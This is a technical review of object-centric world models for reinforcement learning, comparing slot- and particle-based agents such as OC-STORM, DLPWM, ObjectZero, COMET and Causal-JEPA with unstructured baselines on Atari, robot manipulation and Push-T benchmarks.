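The baselines are weaker than the published versions of the same agents. Zhang and colleagues used a lighter STORM to make decisions quickly enough for Hollow Knight. It averages 114.2% on Atari, while the original STORM averages 122%. Their DreamerV3 baseline averages 106.6%, well below the published mean of 125% that *NASDAQ* (2026) quotes. Adding objects raises the DreamerV3 score to 119.4%, which is still below the published mean.

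OC-STORM's mean of 134.8% is higher than DreamerV3's published 125%, but its median is lower, at 43.8% against 49%. OC-STORM scores higher in 13 games and DreamerV3 in 12, and the gaps vary widely in size. OC-STORM wins Pong by about the maximum margin, while DreamerV3 narrowly loses. In Up N Down, DreamerV3 scores 46,910 and OC-STORM 6,623. In some games, differences between the agents' training settings matter at least as much as object structure.

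The best agents on this benchmark score much higher. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) combines an unstructured world model with tree search, which simulates many sequences of actions before each move. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) introduces a model-free agent that averages several value networks. It also lists scores for BBF, a large model-free agent from 2023. *Simulus* (2025) is a world-model agent without tree search. The table includes the interquartile mean (IQM), which averages the middle half of all runs to exclude extreme results.

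| Agent | Mean | Median | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero V2 | 242.8% | 128.6% | – |
| BBF | 224.7% | 91.7% | 104.5% |
| Stabilized Q-learning | 179.9% | 104.5% | 107.0% |
| Simulus | – | – | 99.0% |
| DyMoDreamer | 156.6% | 71.3% | – |
| OC-STORM | 134.8% | 43.8% | – |
| DreamerV3, published | 125% | 49% | – |

OC-STORM averages 72% on its middle 14 games, a rough equivalent of an IQM, which is well below the three values in the table. Some of the stronger agents also use far more computation. Feigenbaum and colleagues raised the IQM from 84% to 96% by combining five BBF networks, which took eight times as much computation. They trained both agents with fewer updates per interaction than BBF normally uses, so their BBF score is lower than the one in the table.

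None of the leading agents in the table divides its latent into objects, so high scores on Atari don't require object structure. Adding object structure to one of these agents could still help, and would be a more demanding test than adding it to a light version of STORM.

DyMoDreamer addresses the problem with small objects without requiring annotations. It compares each frame with the previous one, keeps the regions around any pixels that changed, and encodes them in a second latent alongside DreamerV3's usual one. This makes moving balls and bullets stand out even when they are tiny. All moving objects share the second latent instead of each having its own vector. DyMoDreamer's mean is 22 points higher than OC-STORM's, and its median is 28 points higher. The two agents have different codebases, so the gap doesn't show which idea is better, but part of OC-STORM's gain may come from drawing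 attention to small objects rather than from representing them separately.

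## Accurate prediction with weaker control in DLPWM

DLPWM, an object-centric world model from November 2025, finds objects in the pixels without supervision, and its policy acts only on the resulting object vectors. OC-STORM, by contrast, needed a person to mark the objects, and its policy could also use the whole image. In simulated lifting tasks, DLPWM predicted images about as accurately as DreamerV3, but its policy performed worse. This is the clearest evidence so far that accurate prediction in an object-centric model does not guarantee good control.

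### Latent particles

DLPWM describes a scene with latent particles instead of slots. The numbers in a slot have no fixed meaning, whereas a particle reserves some of its numbers for known properties. Daniel, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Particle World Models*, write a particle as

$$z=[z_p,\;z_s,\;z_d,\;z_t,\;z_f]$$

- **Position** $z_p$ gives two coordinates in the image.
- **Scale** $z_s$ gives the height and width of a box around the object.
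- **Depth** $z_d$ determines which particle covers another. It need not match the real distance from the camera.
- **Transparency** $z_t$ runs from 0 for an invisible particle to 1 for a fully visible one.
- **Appearance** $z_f$ is a short list of learned features.

Six numbers describe a particle's first four properties. In the two environments where Daniel and colleagues test control, another four describe its appearance, so each particle has 10 numbers, compared with 128 for a slot in SOLD. A separate vector describes the background.

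In Daniel and colleagues' version, the encoder divides the image into patches and proposes one point of interest in each. A small network then uses a crop around each point to correct the position and estimate the scale, depth and transparency. The appearance features come from a second crop, fitted to the new position and scale.

The decoder draws each particle as a small picture with a mask and pastes it into the scene. Where particles overlap, particle $i$ gets the weight

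$$w_i=\frac{a_i\,\sigma(-z_{d,i})}{\sum_j a_j\,\sigma(-z_{d,j})}$$

Here $a_i$ is the particle's opacity at that pixel and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two opaque particles have depths of −2 and 2, the first gets 88% of the weight and the second 12%.

Without a further constraint, the model could keep one visible particle in every patch, regardless of where the objects are. Daniel and colleagues therefore add a penalty equal to the sum of the squared transparency values. Four fully visible particles on one cube incur four times the penalty of a single particle that covers it.

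DLPWM predicts the next particles from the current particles and the robot's action. An aggregator then combines the particles into one vector, as a pooling network does with slots. The developers tried two aggregators: a graph network in which every particle connects to an extra output node, and a transformer modelled on SOLD's, with one output vector and one spare vector. The actor and critic learn the same way as Dreamer's.

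### The lifting experiments

The DLPWM paper compares the model with DreamerV3 on Cube Lift, a task in the robot simulator RoboSuite. The agent receives rewards in three phases, for reaching, grasping and lifting the cube, and the reward is highest when the cube leaves the table.

They also built a variant called the Generalization Arena, in which the object is a cube, a ring or an L-shaped profile, and is red, blue or green. Seven of the nine shape-colour pairs appear in training, and the other two are held out for testing. Every shape and colour still appears in training, so the held-out pairs test new combinations, not new properties. The experiments used 50,000 offline steps, which rely on recorded data, and two random seeds.

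DLPWM's reconstructions were better than DreamerV3's or close to them, and its predictions were about equally accurate. The same was true for the held-out pairs, so the particle representation generalized to new combinations, but DreamerV3 generalized about as well without object structure.

The policies differed more. DLPWM learned to move the gripper to the object but struggled to grasp and lift it, and DreamerV3 did better. Grasping requires more precise positioning than reaching, and the fingers must also close at the right moment.

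Object structure also has little opportunity to help in these tasks, because the agent only has to lift one object. SOLD and the model-free slot agents had their clearest gains in tasks where the agent had to compare several objects.

### The shift before contact

To find out why the policy failed, the developers examined 39 events in which the arm touched an object. The object's latents shifted as the arm approached, before contact. The object had not yet moved, so the shift came from how the model encodes the scene. The developers concluded that this drift makes policy learning unstable.

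The way particles are encoded is a plausible cause. The encoder estimates a particle's properties from a crop, and the gripper enters that crop as it closes in on the cube. The particle's features may then describe both the cube and part of the gripper, and its estimated position may shift. In Daniel and colleagues' newer encoder, the gripper could also affect the cube's particle in another way, because the encoder adjusts each particle's depth and appearance using all the other particles.

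This kind of drift could plausibly ruin a grasp. The actor has learned what to do when the cube's particle has certain values, and those values change just when precision matters most. The critic and reward predictor take the same particles as input, so their estimates could become inaccurate at the same time.

The 39 events show only a correlation. DreamerV3's latent also changes as the arm approaches, since it encodes the arm and the cube together, yet DreamerV3 learned the task better. A changing latent is harmful only if the policy can't account for the change. Some of the shift may be useful because it indicates that the gripper is near.

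Other parts of DLPWM could also be at fault. The aggregator might lose the cube's exact position, or the training data might contain too few successful grasps for the model to learn what happens after one. A direct test would hold the cube's particle fixed until the gripper touches the cube, or replace the particle's position with the cube's true position. If grasping then improved, the diagnosis would be much stronger. It would also help to know whether the shift is larger in failed grasps.

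The developers suggest smoothing the latents over time but did not try it. Contact causes sudden changes, so a smoothed latent might respond too slowly to show the moment when a cube slips out of the gripper.

Two seeds are also very few. If an agent succeeded in 40% of episodes in one run and 50% in the other, a standard 95% confidence interval for its average success rate would span the whole range from 0% to 100%. The finding that DLPWM reaches the object but seldom lifts it is more informative than the exact gap in reward, because it shows the stage where the policy fails.

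Object-centric agents can learn to lift blocks. SOLD did, and so have agents that use tree search over slots. FIOC-WM provides some indirect support for the idea that contact needs special treatment. *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* argues that most object-centric methods leave interactions implicit, and FIOC-WM did worse on Libero when its model no longer singled out the objects that were interacting. But that ablation changed how the model predicts interactions and did not measure drift in the encoder.

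### How accurate images can hide control errors

A common measure of image accuracy is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and MSE is the mean squared error over all pixels,

$$\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{MSE}}$$

Suppose a model predicts a 128 by 128 image perfectly, except that it draws a 10-pixel-wide cube two pixels too far to the right. This makes 40 of the 16,384 pixels wrong. If the cube and the table differ in brightness by 0.5, the MSE is about 0.0006 and the PSNR is about 32 (higher is better). Daniel and colleagues report a PSNR of 28.4 for their model on Sketchy, a dataset of real robot videos. Yet if the cube is 4 cm wide, it is 8 mm from its predicted position, which could be enough to make a grasp miss.

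Daniel and colleagues note that visual metrics tend to emphasize large entities. Averaging over time similarly gives little weight to a grasp, which takes up only a few frames. Two models can therefore have equal scores even if one is much less accurate around the gripper. Conversely, a blurred background lowers the score without affecting the grasp.

A second problem is that the policy reads latents and never sees the predicted image. If $d$ is the decoder and $\pi$ the policy, two latents $z$ and $z'$ can satisfy

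$$d(z)\approx d(z')\quad\text{while}\quad \pi(z)\neq\pi(z')$$

For example, a particle's position could drift two pixels to the right while its appearance features place the cube two pixels to the left of the particle's centre. The image would look the same, but a policy relying on the position would aim at the wrong place. Positions can therefore drift before contact even when reconstructions are excellent.

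Finally, image metrics usually compare predictions with recorded trajectories, but an actor trained in imagination is trained to choose actions with high predicted reward, including some that may score well only because the model overestimates their reward. Errors in the object's position and in the predicted reward around contact would be more informative about control than an average error over all pixels.

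### Dyn-O and its returns

*Dyn-O* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer advantage in prediction. Its model builds slots from the patch features of Cosmos, a pretrained image encoder. Attention relates the slots to one another and to the action, and a recurrent network called a state-space model then predicts how each slot changes over time.

During training, masks from SAM2 tell each slot which object to attend to. Running SAM2 at every step of a game would be too slow, so Dyn-O learns to work without it. After $n$ of $N$ training updates, the probability of leaving out the mask is

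$$\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log(1+N)}$$

This removes the help quickly. The listed settings imply about 234,000 updates, so the probability reaches 63% when training is 1% complete.

Wang and colleagues tested Dyn-O on Procgen, a set of two-dimensional games with randomly generated levels. For each game, a trained policy collected a million transitions from 200 levels. The models then predicted 20 steps ahead in 500 unseen levels. The table shows PSNR and the Fréchet video distance (FVD), which compares the statistics of predicted and real videos. Lower FVD is better.

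| Game | FVD, DreamerV3 | FVD, Dyn-O | PSNR, DreamerV3 | PSNR, Dyn-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 567 | 127 | 19.3 | 20.3 |
| CaveFlyer | 1,105 | 878 | 12.0 | 10.8 |
| CoinRun | 530 | 266 | 14.2 | 13.6 |
| Dodgeball | 904 | 373 | 16.1 | 20.9 |
| Ninja | 423 | 314 | 12.6 | 12.0 |
| StarPilot | 626 | 211 | 20.0 | 20.6 |
| **Average** | 693 | 361 | 15.7 | 16.3 |

Wang and colleagues say they used seven games, but their averages match these six, which exclude Jumper. Dyn-O has a better FVD in every game, while DreamerV3 has a higher PSNR in three. Dyn-O leads in average PSNR only because of Dodgeball; without that game, DreamerV3 averages 15.6 and Dyn-O 15.4.

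A version of Dyn-O that predicts 196 image patches instead of slots helps isolate the effect of grouping. Its average FVD is 538, between those of the full model and DreamerV3. In Dodgeball, its PSNR is 20.3, so most of the full model's gain over DreamerV3 in that game doesn't depend on slots. The full model still predicts better on average, with only 31 to 63 vectors depending on the game. Some of this advantage may come from the SAM2 masks, which neither of the other models received. DreamerV3 also had to use the frozen Cosmos features instead of its own encoder, which normally adapts to the game.

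The July 2025 preprint by Wang and colleagues contains no experiments on control. The NeurIPS version adds returns for three games, averaged over three seeds:

| Features given to the policy | BigFish | StarPilot | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos patches | 0.90 ± 0.02 | 8.80 ± 0.47 | 8.00 ± 0.18 |
| Dyn-O slots | 7.67 ± 4.02 | 19.19 ± 0.88 | 8.95 ± 0.38 |

Slots give higher returns in all three games, with a large and consistent gain in StarPilot. But these policies learned from fixed features by playing the real games, using PPG, a model-free method related to PPO. They didn't use Dyn-O's predictions of the future, so the returns are evidence about its encoder and don't show whether Dyn-O's more accurate rollouts would train a better policy than DreamerV3's.

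Dyn-O's slot encoder was trained on a million transitions from each game, while the Cosmos features are general-purpose. Some of the gain may therefore come from the additional training rather than from grouping pixels into objects.

Dyn-O has a component relevant to DLPWM's drift. Like FIOC-WM, it divides each object's description into static and dynamic parts, and it penalizes changes in the static part over time. In CoinRun, a simple classifier recovered an object's colour values from the static part with 67% to 82% accuracy, but its position with only 35% to 38%, not far above the 28% to 29% for random features. A model can therefore learn a fairly stable description of how an object looks. Wang and colleagues did not test whether this description stays stable during contact, and even a stable description of appearance would not prevent errors in position.

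### Control with Latent Particle World Models

Daniel and colleagues' model, LPWM, uses an improved form of the particles described above. It predicts real robot videos better than earlier object-centric models, and it usually beats a patch-based version with the same architecture and number of parameters. On Bridge, a dataset of robots following written instructions, LPWM has an FVD of 48, compared with 147 for the patch version. On BAIR, which shows a robot pushing objects at random, the two are almost equal.

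LPWM first learns from videos without recorded actions. For every particle, it infers a latent action, a list of seven numbers that accounts for the particle's change from one frame to the next. One network infers latent actions from both frames, and another learns to predict them from earlier frames alone. Separate latent actions let the model represent a gripper and a falling block changing independently.

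LPWM controls a robot through imitation learning. A small transformer learns from demonstrations to turn the particles' latent actions into one robot command. Given an image of the goal, LPWM generates a sequence of particles that leads towards it, converts the sequence into commands, executes them and repeats the process. It has no reward predictor, and Daniel and colleagues leave reward modelling for reinforcement learning to future work.

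They tested this method on PandaPush, where a robot arm pushes cubes to match a picture, and on OGBench-Scene, where a robot handles objects such as drawers and buttons. The table gives success rates for LPWM and the two strongest baselines in each environment.

| Task | LPWM | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| PandaPush, 1 cube | 92.7% | EC Diffuser 94.8%, EC Diffusion Policy 88.7% |
| PandaPush, 2 cubes | 74.0% | EC Diffuser 91.7%, EC Diffusion Policy 38.8% |
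| PandaPush, 3 cubes | 62.1% | EC Diffuser 89.4%, EC Diffusion Policy 66.8% |
| OGBench-Scene, task 1 | 100% | HIQL 80%, GCIVL 84% |
| OGBench-Scene, task 2 | 6% | HIQL 81%, GCIVL 24% |
| OGBench-Scene, task 3 | 89% | HIQL 61%, GCIVL 16% |

LPWM falls further behind EC Diffuser as the number of cubes grows. EC Diffuser also uses latent particles, so object structure doesn't explain the gap. EC Diffuser had the advantage of a separate policy for each number of cubes, while a single LPWM covered all three. On OGBench-Scene, LPWM does very well on two tasks and almost completely fails on a third. All the methods fail on the two hardest tasks, except for HIQL, which scores 20% on one of them.

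These control tests don't include DreamerV3 or the patch-based version of LPWM, so they show that particles can support manipulation but not whether particles helped or hurt.

Daniel and colleagues also found that latent actions good enough for generating video can work poorly for control. Performance got worse when they fed the latent actions that LPWM proposes directly to the transformer that outputs robot commands. It worked best to imagine the particles first and then infer the latent actions again from the imagined sequence, because the transformer had trained on latent actions inferred that way. The researchers suggest that the proposed latent actions may be noisier or distributed differently than the inferred ones.

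LPWM may reduce the drift seen in DLPWM, because it trains the encoder and the predictor together and penalizes the encoder when its particles differ from the predicted ones. This would discourage random shifts, but it would do less against a shift that occurs every time the arm approaches, since the predictor could learn to predict it.

An object's description could also become less stable because each particle can move only within a region around its original patch. When an object leaves that region, its features pass to nearby particles, so a cube may change particles as it is lifted. This avoids the errors of explicit tracking, but the policy has to recognize the cube each time it changes particles. Daniel and colleagues did not measure how particles change around contact, so it is unknown whether LPWM solves DLPWM's problem.

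## Tree search over slots in ObjectZero and COMET

SOLD and DLPWM use their world models only to train a policy, which then acts without looking ahead. ObjectZero and COMET, two agents from 2026, search through a tree of possible futures before every action. ObjectZero builds on EfficientZero V2 and COMET builds on UniZero, both of which use a single unstructured latent. Replacing that latent with slots leaves much of the learning method unchanged, so each agent is a closer match to its baseline than SOLD is to DreamerV3.

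### How search trains an agent

Both designs descend from MuZero, an agent from 2020 that mastered Go, chess and Atari games by planning with a learned model. MuZero learns three functions:

$$x_t=h(o_{\le t},a_{<t}),\qquad (\hat r_t,x_{t+1})=g(x_t,a_t),\qquad (\pi_t,\hat v_t)=f(x_t)$$

The representation function $h$ turns past observations and actions into a latent $x_t$. The dynamics function $g$ predicts the reward and latent that would follow an action. The prediction function $f$ gives each action a probability, $\pi_t$, and estimates the value $\hat v_t$, the future return.

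Monte Carlo tree search uses these functions to look ahead from the current latent. It runs a fixed number of simulations, 50 per decision in COMET. Each simulation follows a path down the tree, favouring actions that have a high estimated value, have a high probability under the policy or have rarely been tried in earlier simulations. At the end of the path, $g$ adds a new latent and $f$ estimates its value. The search then uses this estimate to update the values of all the actions on the path.

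Promising actions collect more visits, so the visit counts $N$ describe a better policy than the one that guided the search. They become the policy's training target:

$$p(a)=\frac{N(a)^{1/T}}{\sum_b N(b)^{1/T}}$$

Suppose three actions receive 30, 15 and 5 visits. With a temperature $T$ of 1, their targets are 60%, 30% and 10%. With COMET's temperature of 0.25, the target for the most visited action rises to 94%.

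The search can also supply value targets. EfficientZero V2 averages the returns estimated in its simulations, but it uses recorded rewards early in training and for recent data. COMET adds five recorded rewards to an estimate of all later rewards.

Unlike DreamerV3, EfficientZero V2 and UniZero don't depend on reconstructing the image. *Reinforcement Learning* explains that MuZero trains its latent to predict rewards, values and the policy found by search, and that EfficientZero adds a loss for predicting its own next latent. An unstructured latent can therefore discard details that don't affect decisions. The slot versions are less able to do this because their encoders are pretrained to reconstruct images or image features and then frozen.

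### ROCA looks one step ahead

Before ObjectZero, Ugadiarov and colleagues tested a simpler form of lookahead in their agent ROCA. It has no search tree, but its critic uses a world model to rate an action:

$$Q(z,a)=\hat R(z,a)+\gamma\hat V(z+\Delta z)$$

Here $z$ is the set of slots, $\Delta z$ is the predicted change, $\hat R$ is the predicted reward and $\hat V$ is the estimated value of the next state. The slots come from a frozen SLATE encoder, and graph networks compute everything else.

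ROCA's results against DreamerV3 depended on the task. On a 5 by 5 grid, where the agent moves four shapes into a target, DreamerV3 learned slightly faster and more steadily, but ROCA ended with a higher return. The two agents performed similarly when shapes had to push one another. ROCA led on Object Reaching after 200,000 steps. On a 10 by 10 grid with seven movable shapes, DreamerV3 never reached a positive return, while ROCA typically moved five of the seven to the target.

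DreamerV3 learned faster on PushCube, a visually richer robot task. Ugadiarov and colleagues attribute this to the slots, which matched the true objects less closely there (a score of 65%) than on the grids (over 90%).

They also checked whether pretraining alone could explain ROCA's gains. DreamerV3 learned no faster when given an encoder from a copy that had already solved the task. In another ablation, adding a world model to the critic did not improve an agent that averaged its slots into one vector, but adding one to an agent that kept its slots separate helped. The benefit of ROCA's world model thus seems to depend on object structure.

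### What ObjectZero changes

Vakhitov and colleagues built ObjectZero directly on EfficientZero V2's code. The original agent is a demanding baseline: in *EfficientZero V2*, it beat DreamerV3 on 50 of 66 tasks with limited data. Its search samples a set of actions and repeatedly drops those with the lowest estimated values, so that most simulations go to the best candidates. ObjectZero keeps this search but changes the following parts:

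| Part | EfficientZero V2 | ObjectZero |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | CNN, trained with the agent | SLATE or DINOSAUR, frozen |
| Images for pretraining | none | 1 million for Object Reaching, 300,000 for Block Lifting |
| Dynamics model | CNN | graph network |
| Reward, value and policy models | CNN and MLP | graph network and MLP |
| Error in the predicted latent | negative cosine similarity | mean squared error |
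| Limit on gradient size | default | lowered to 0.5 |
| Learning rate | default | 0.02 on Block Lifting, default on Object Reaching |

DINOSAUR is a slot encoder for more realistic scenes. It learns to reconstruct patch features from a pretrained vision network instead of raw pixels. For Block Lifting, it divides the image into five slots of 64 numbers each.

The dynamics model predicts each slot's next state from the slot itself, the action and messages from all the other slots:

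$$\hat s^{\,i}_{t+1}=\text{node}\Big(s^i_t,\;a_t,\;\sum_{j\ne i}\text{edge}(s^i_t,s^j_t,a_t)\Big)$$

The edge network computes the effect of slot $j$ on slot $i$, and the node network combines these effects. To produce a reward, value or policy, similar networks process every slot, and an MLP takes as input the sum of their outputs, which doesn't depend on slot order. To keep each slot on the same object over time, ObjectZero starts the encoder on each new frame from the previous frame's slots.

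ObjectZero and EfficientZero V2 performed about equally on Object Reaching and Block Lifting, with three seeds per agent. On Object Reaching, ObjectZero learned faster than all the other baselines, including DreamerV3 and ROCA. On Block Lifting, it slightly outperformed DreamerV3 and ROCA and did better than the model-free slot agents from Yoon and colleagues and from Stanić and colleagues.

### What equal performance implies

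Slots therefore caused almost no loss of performance on two robot tasks, compared with a stronger unstructured agent than most slot agents have been tested against. Neither task gives slots much of an advantage, because the agent doesn't need to compare objects. It has to find a cube of a known colour in Object Reaching and lift the only cube in Block Lifting. The slot agent still matched EfficientZero V2, with an encoder that can't adapt to the task, which is evidence that slots don't inevitably cause a large loss.

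ObjectZero's result is also evidence that DLPWM's failure is not typical. ObjectZero's return, which includes rewards for partial progress, was as high as that of an unstructured agent. *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning* (2025), which introduced DLPWM, used the same robot simulator, but DLPWM rarely got beyond reaching the cube.

Slots may still have affected performance despite the equal scores, because a benefit from the graph networks could have cancelled out harm from the frozen encoder. Vakhitov and colleagues didn't separate these effects, which they could have done by, for example, giving the graph networks frozen patch features instead of slots. Three seeds may also be too few to detect a moderate difference in either direction.

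Data and tuning both favoured ObjectZero. Its pretraining used images collected by a random policy in the same environments, while EfficientZero V2 had no comparable data. If these images count as interactions, ObjectZero needed more data for the same result. Vakhitov and colleagues also tuned ObjectZero's settings but left EfficientZero V2 at its defaults.

The small lead over DreamerV3 is less informative than the tie with EfficientZero V2, because DreamerV3 might have closed the gap with more training. Its training ratio, which controls how much it learns from replayed experience per interaction, was 128 in the ObjectZero experiments. Ugadiarov and colleagues had raised it to 512 because more frequent training improved sample efficiency.

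### How COMET connects actions to objects

COMET starts from a different unstructured agent, *UniZero* (2024), whose world model is a transformer. In *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues (2026) replaced UniZero's single latent with slots from a frozen encoder.

UniZero's transformer reads an alternating sequence of state vectors and action vectors. It predicts the policy and value from its output at the state's position, and the reward and next state from its output at the action's position.

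This arrangement doesn't suit slots. With ten slots of 192 numbers each, the model must produce 1,920 numbers from the single output vector at the action's position. The transformer can read every slot, but it has to encode all the objects' futures in that one vector before separating them again. Vakhitov and colleagues report that versions with this bottleneck performed poorly, but give no scores.

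COMET instead makes one copy of the action for each slot. It joins the action vector $a_t$ to slot $s^i_t$ and passes the pair through a small network shared by all slots:

$$a^i_t=\text{MLP}(a_t\oplus s^i_t)$$

The symbol $\oplus$ denotes concatenation. The transformer then uses each $a^i_t$ to predict the next state of slot $i$, so no single vector has to describe the whole scene. For example, the command "move left" can produce one vector for the gripper and another for a distant cube. *Slot-MPC* more simply adds the same action vector to every slot, so the transformer has to infer which objects the action affects.

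COMET uses causal attention for its policy and value, which reduces the influence of slots with low relevance scores. Nishimoto and Matsubara introduced this form of attention in STICA.

### COMET task by task

Vakhitov and colleagues compared COMET with UniZero, Yoon and colleagues' PPO agent, and Object-Centric Dreamer on eight tasks, using three seeds. Object-Centric Dreamer is a 2025 agent that replaces Dreamer's recurrent model with an object-centric one and uses graph networks to model interactions. They tested SOLD only on the three tasks with continuous actions, because a version for discrete actions didn't learn reliably. They didn't test DreamerV3 or EfficientZero V2.

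The results appear as learning curves, without a table of scores. Vakhitov and colleagues describe them as follows:

| Task | Training steps | COMET against the baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Object Goal | 500,000 | better |
| Object Comparison | 500,000 | faster learning and better final performance |
| Property Comparison | 500,000 | faster learning and better final performance |
| Object Interaction | 2 million | comparable |
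| Object Reaching | 500,000 | no ranking stated |
| Defend the Line | 1 million | comparable |
| Cube Pushing | 500,000 | moderate, behind Object-Centric Dreamer |
| Block Lifting | 500,000 | moderate, behind Object-Centric Dreamer |

In Defend the Line, a task from the shooting game VizDoom, monsters keep approaching and the agent scores a point for each one it kills. Vakhitov and colleagues suggest that relevance scores help little in this task because most objects matter. Object Interaction is difficult for a different reason, because the agent reaches its goal indirectly by pushing. In example rollouts, COMET's predictions became inaccurate when objects came close together, and the encoder's slots also stopped matching those from earlier frames. This resembles the shift before contact in DLPWM.

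They attribute the weak results on Cube Pushing and Block Lifting to encoders that sometimes merge the cube with the background. Object-Centric Dreamer did better with the same encoders, so it must have made better use of the slots, and poor slots can't be the whole explanation. In Block Lifting, the cube also starts in the same place every time, so an unstructured agent has little need to locate it.

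### Whether COMET's lead lasts

The main claim is that COMET has a higher average score early in training. Vakhitov and colleagues calculate this average by dividing each agent's performance on a task by a reference value for the best result on that task, then averaging over tasks at the same fraction of the training budget. Budgets differ by task, so 20% of training is 100,000 steps on Object Goal and 400,000 on Object Interaction.

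They don't claim that the average lead lasts until the end of training. They report better final performance only on Object Comparison and Property Comparison, so the gain lasts only on tasks where slots had already done well without a world model. An early lead can still matter on a real robot, where interactions are hard to collect.

However, pretraining makes the early lead over UniZero hard to interpret. COMET's encoders learned from 300,000 random images for each of Cube Pushing and Block Lifting, 500,000 for Defend the Line and a million for Object Reaching. Counting those images as interactions would delay COMET's start by 60% of the training budget on Cube Pushing and by twice the budget on Object Reaching. The problem is smaller on the flat tasks, which share one set of pretraining images, and it doesn't affect comparisons with Object-Centric Dreamer or the PPO agent, which used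 the same encoders as COMET.

COMET's success on the comparison tasks is surprising, because Nishimoto and Matsubara had considered causal attention unsuited to them. COMET may succeed because its main transformer lets all the slots exchange information before the relevance scores take effect. The target's vector could then already encode that no other object matches it. Vakhitov and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They also published no ablation of the relevance scores or measurements for the action mechanism, so it is unclear how much either contributes to COMET's gains.

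COMET's relevance scores are an uncertain guide to what the agent is doing, since it can evidently perform well even when they misrepresent the scene. In an example from Object Comparison, the policy usually gives its highest score to the target, as expected. In Property Comparison, COMET also performs well, but its value network gives inappropriate scores to the agent and target. In Defend the Line, a slot showing background gets a high score.

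### Why more slots cost so much more

Vakhitov and colleagues list computing cost as a limitation of both agents. In ObjectZero's graph networks, every slot receives a message from every other slot, so $K$ slots require $K(K-1)$ messages:

| Slots | Messages per prediction |
|---|---|
| 5 | 20 |
| 10 | 90 |
| 20 | 380 |

Doubling the number of slots roughly quadruples the number of messages. Empty slots count too, because the number of slots is fixed in advance to fit the fullest scene. Search repeats these messages for every prediction, so 50 predictions take 1,000 messages with five slots and 4,500 with ten, not counting those added by the reward, value and policy networks.

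The computation for attention also grows with the number of slots. COMET's transformer covers ten time steps, and each step has one vector per slot plus a copy of the action for each slot. With five slots, that makes 100 vectors and 10,000 pairs. An unstructured version over the same ten steps has 20 vectors and 400 pairs. Total computing time rises by less than this factor of 25, because the computation in other parts of the transformer grows only in proportion to the number of vectors.

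Since most objects don't affect one another at any given moment, a model might save computation by ignoring most pairs. Ugadiarov and colleagues tried two versions of ROCA that learned which interactions to suppress, one with a weight for each object and one with a weight for each pair. Neither significantly improved performance. Both computed the messages before multiplying them by the weights, so neither would have saved the computation of those messages. Selecting interactions did improve control in FIOC-WM, the model from *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, but FIOC-WM also uses them as subgoals for its policy, which ROCA doesn't.

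The quadratic growth in computation is still manageable with the few slots these agents use. COMET takes about 18 hours to train for 500,000 steps on one H100, a fast data-centre processor. STICA completes about a thirtieth as many steps per hour on an older A100, although it also has to learn its slots during training. Vakhitov and colleagues give no training times for UniZero or EfficientZero V2, so it is unknown how much time slots add to training either agent.

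## Planning with slots or with image patches

ObjectZero and COMET plan to maximize reward. A world model can also plan without rewards if the agent receives a picture of the result it should produce. In this setting, the main unstructured alternative is a model that keeps a grid of about 200 vectors per frame, rather than DreamerV3. Slots are far more compact than such a grid, so they could save a lot of computing time. The question is how much using them lowers the success rate.

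### Searching for actions that lead to a picture

The agent encodes the current image and the goal image. For each candidate sequence of actions, the world model predicts the latents that would follow. The planner looks for the sequence whose last predicted latent $\hat z_{t+H}$ is closest to the goal latent $z_g$:

$$a^*=\arg\min_{a_{t:t+H-1}}\lVert\hat z_{t+H}-z_g\rVert^2$$

where $H$ is the number of simulated steps. Training the world model takes only recorded images and actions.

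Most of these planners use a form of model predictive control and search with the cross-entropy method. They draw several hundred action sequences from a Gaussian distribution, simulate them and keep those that end closest to the goal. They then refit the distribution to the kept sequences and repeat the process for a fixed number of rounds.

DINO-WM, a world model from 2025, applies this method to patch features. *Sparse Planning in Visual World Models via Cost Gradients* (Xu and Grefenstette, 2026) describes the usual setup, in which DINOv2, a frozen vision network, turns a 224 by 224 image into a 16 by 16 grid of vectors with 384 numbers each. A transformer predicts the whole grid after each action. An object may be spread over many patches, so the transformer has to learn which patches move together. But DINO-WM doesn't use a slot encoder, so it can't lose an object through that encoder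 failing to find it.

### What one decision costs

In Xu and Grefenstette's setup, the planner simulates 300 candidates over 6 steps in each of 30 rounds. With 256 patches, one decision requires

$$300\times30\times6\times256=13{,}824{,}000$$

predictions of a single vector, or token. With six slots instead of 256 patches, it would require 324,000, about 43 times fewer.

Replacing patches with slots reduces computation by more than the roughly 43-fold drop in the number of vectors, because the computation for attention grows with the number of pairs, as in COMET. One frame has 65,536 pairs of patches and 36 pairs of slots, a ratio of 1,820. If patch and slot vectors have the same width, the total reduction is between 43-fold and 1,820-fold.

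The slot encoder adds little computation to the search, because it processes each new observation and the goal only once, while the dynamics model runs thousands of simulations. Most of the extra work comes before the search, when someone has to train the encoder and check that it separates the objects.

### Causal-JEPA on Push-T

*Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) makes the closest comparison between slots and patches. All its models start from frozen DINOv2 features. In the slot versions, the VideoSAUR encoder groups these features into four slots of 128 numbers each. One token for the robot's action and another for its position and motion bring the total to six.

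Causal-JEPA predicts future slots directly, without reconstructing images. During training it also hides the recent history of some slots and has to fill it in. A hidden slot $i$ at time $\tau$ becomes

$$\tilde z^{\,i}_\tau=\phi(z^i_{t_0})+e_\tau$$

Here $z^i_{t_0}$ is the slot's value in the earliest frame, $\phi$ is a learned linear map and $e_\tau$ marks the time. The model needs the early value to identify the hidden object because slots have no order. A model can usually predict an object's next position from its last few positions. When those are hidden, it has to use the other objects, for example by inferring a block's movement from that of whatever pushed it.

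The control test is Push-T, a two-dimensional task in which a round pusher must move a T-shaped block to a position and angle shown in the goal image. The results were:

| Model | Tokens × numbers per token | Success |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 196 × 384 | 91.33% |
| DINO-WM with a variant of DINOv2 | 196 × 384 | 88.00% |
| DINO-WM's predictor with slots | 6 × 128 | 60.67% |
| Causal-JEPA without hidden histories | 6 × 128 | 76.00% |
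| Causal-JEPA | 6 × 128 | 88.67% |

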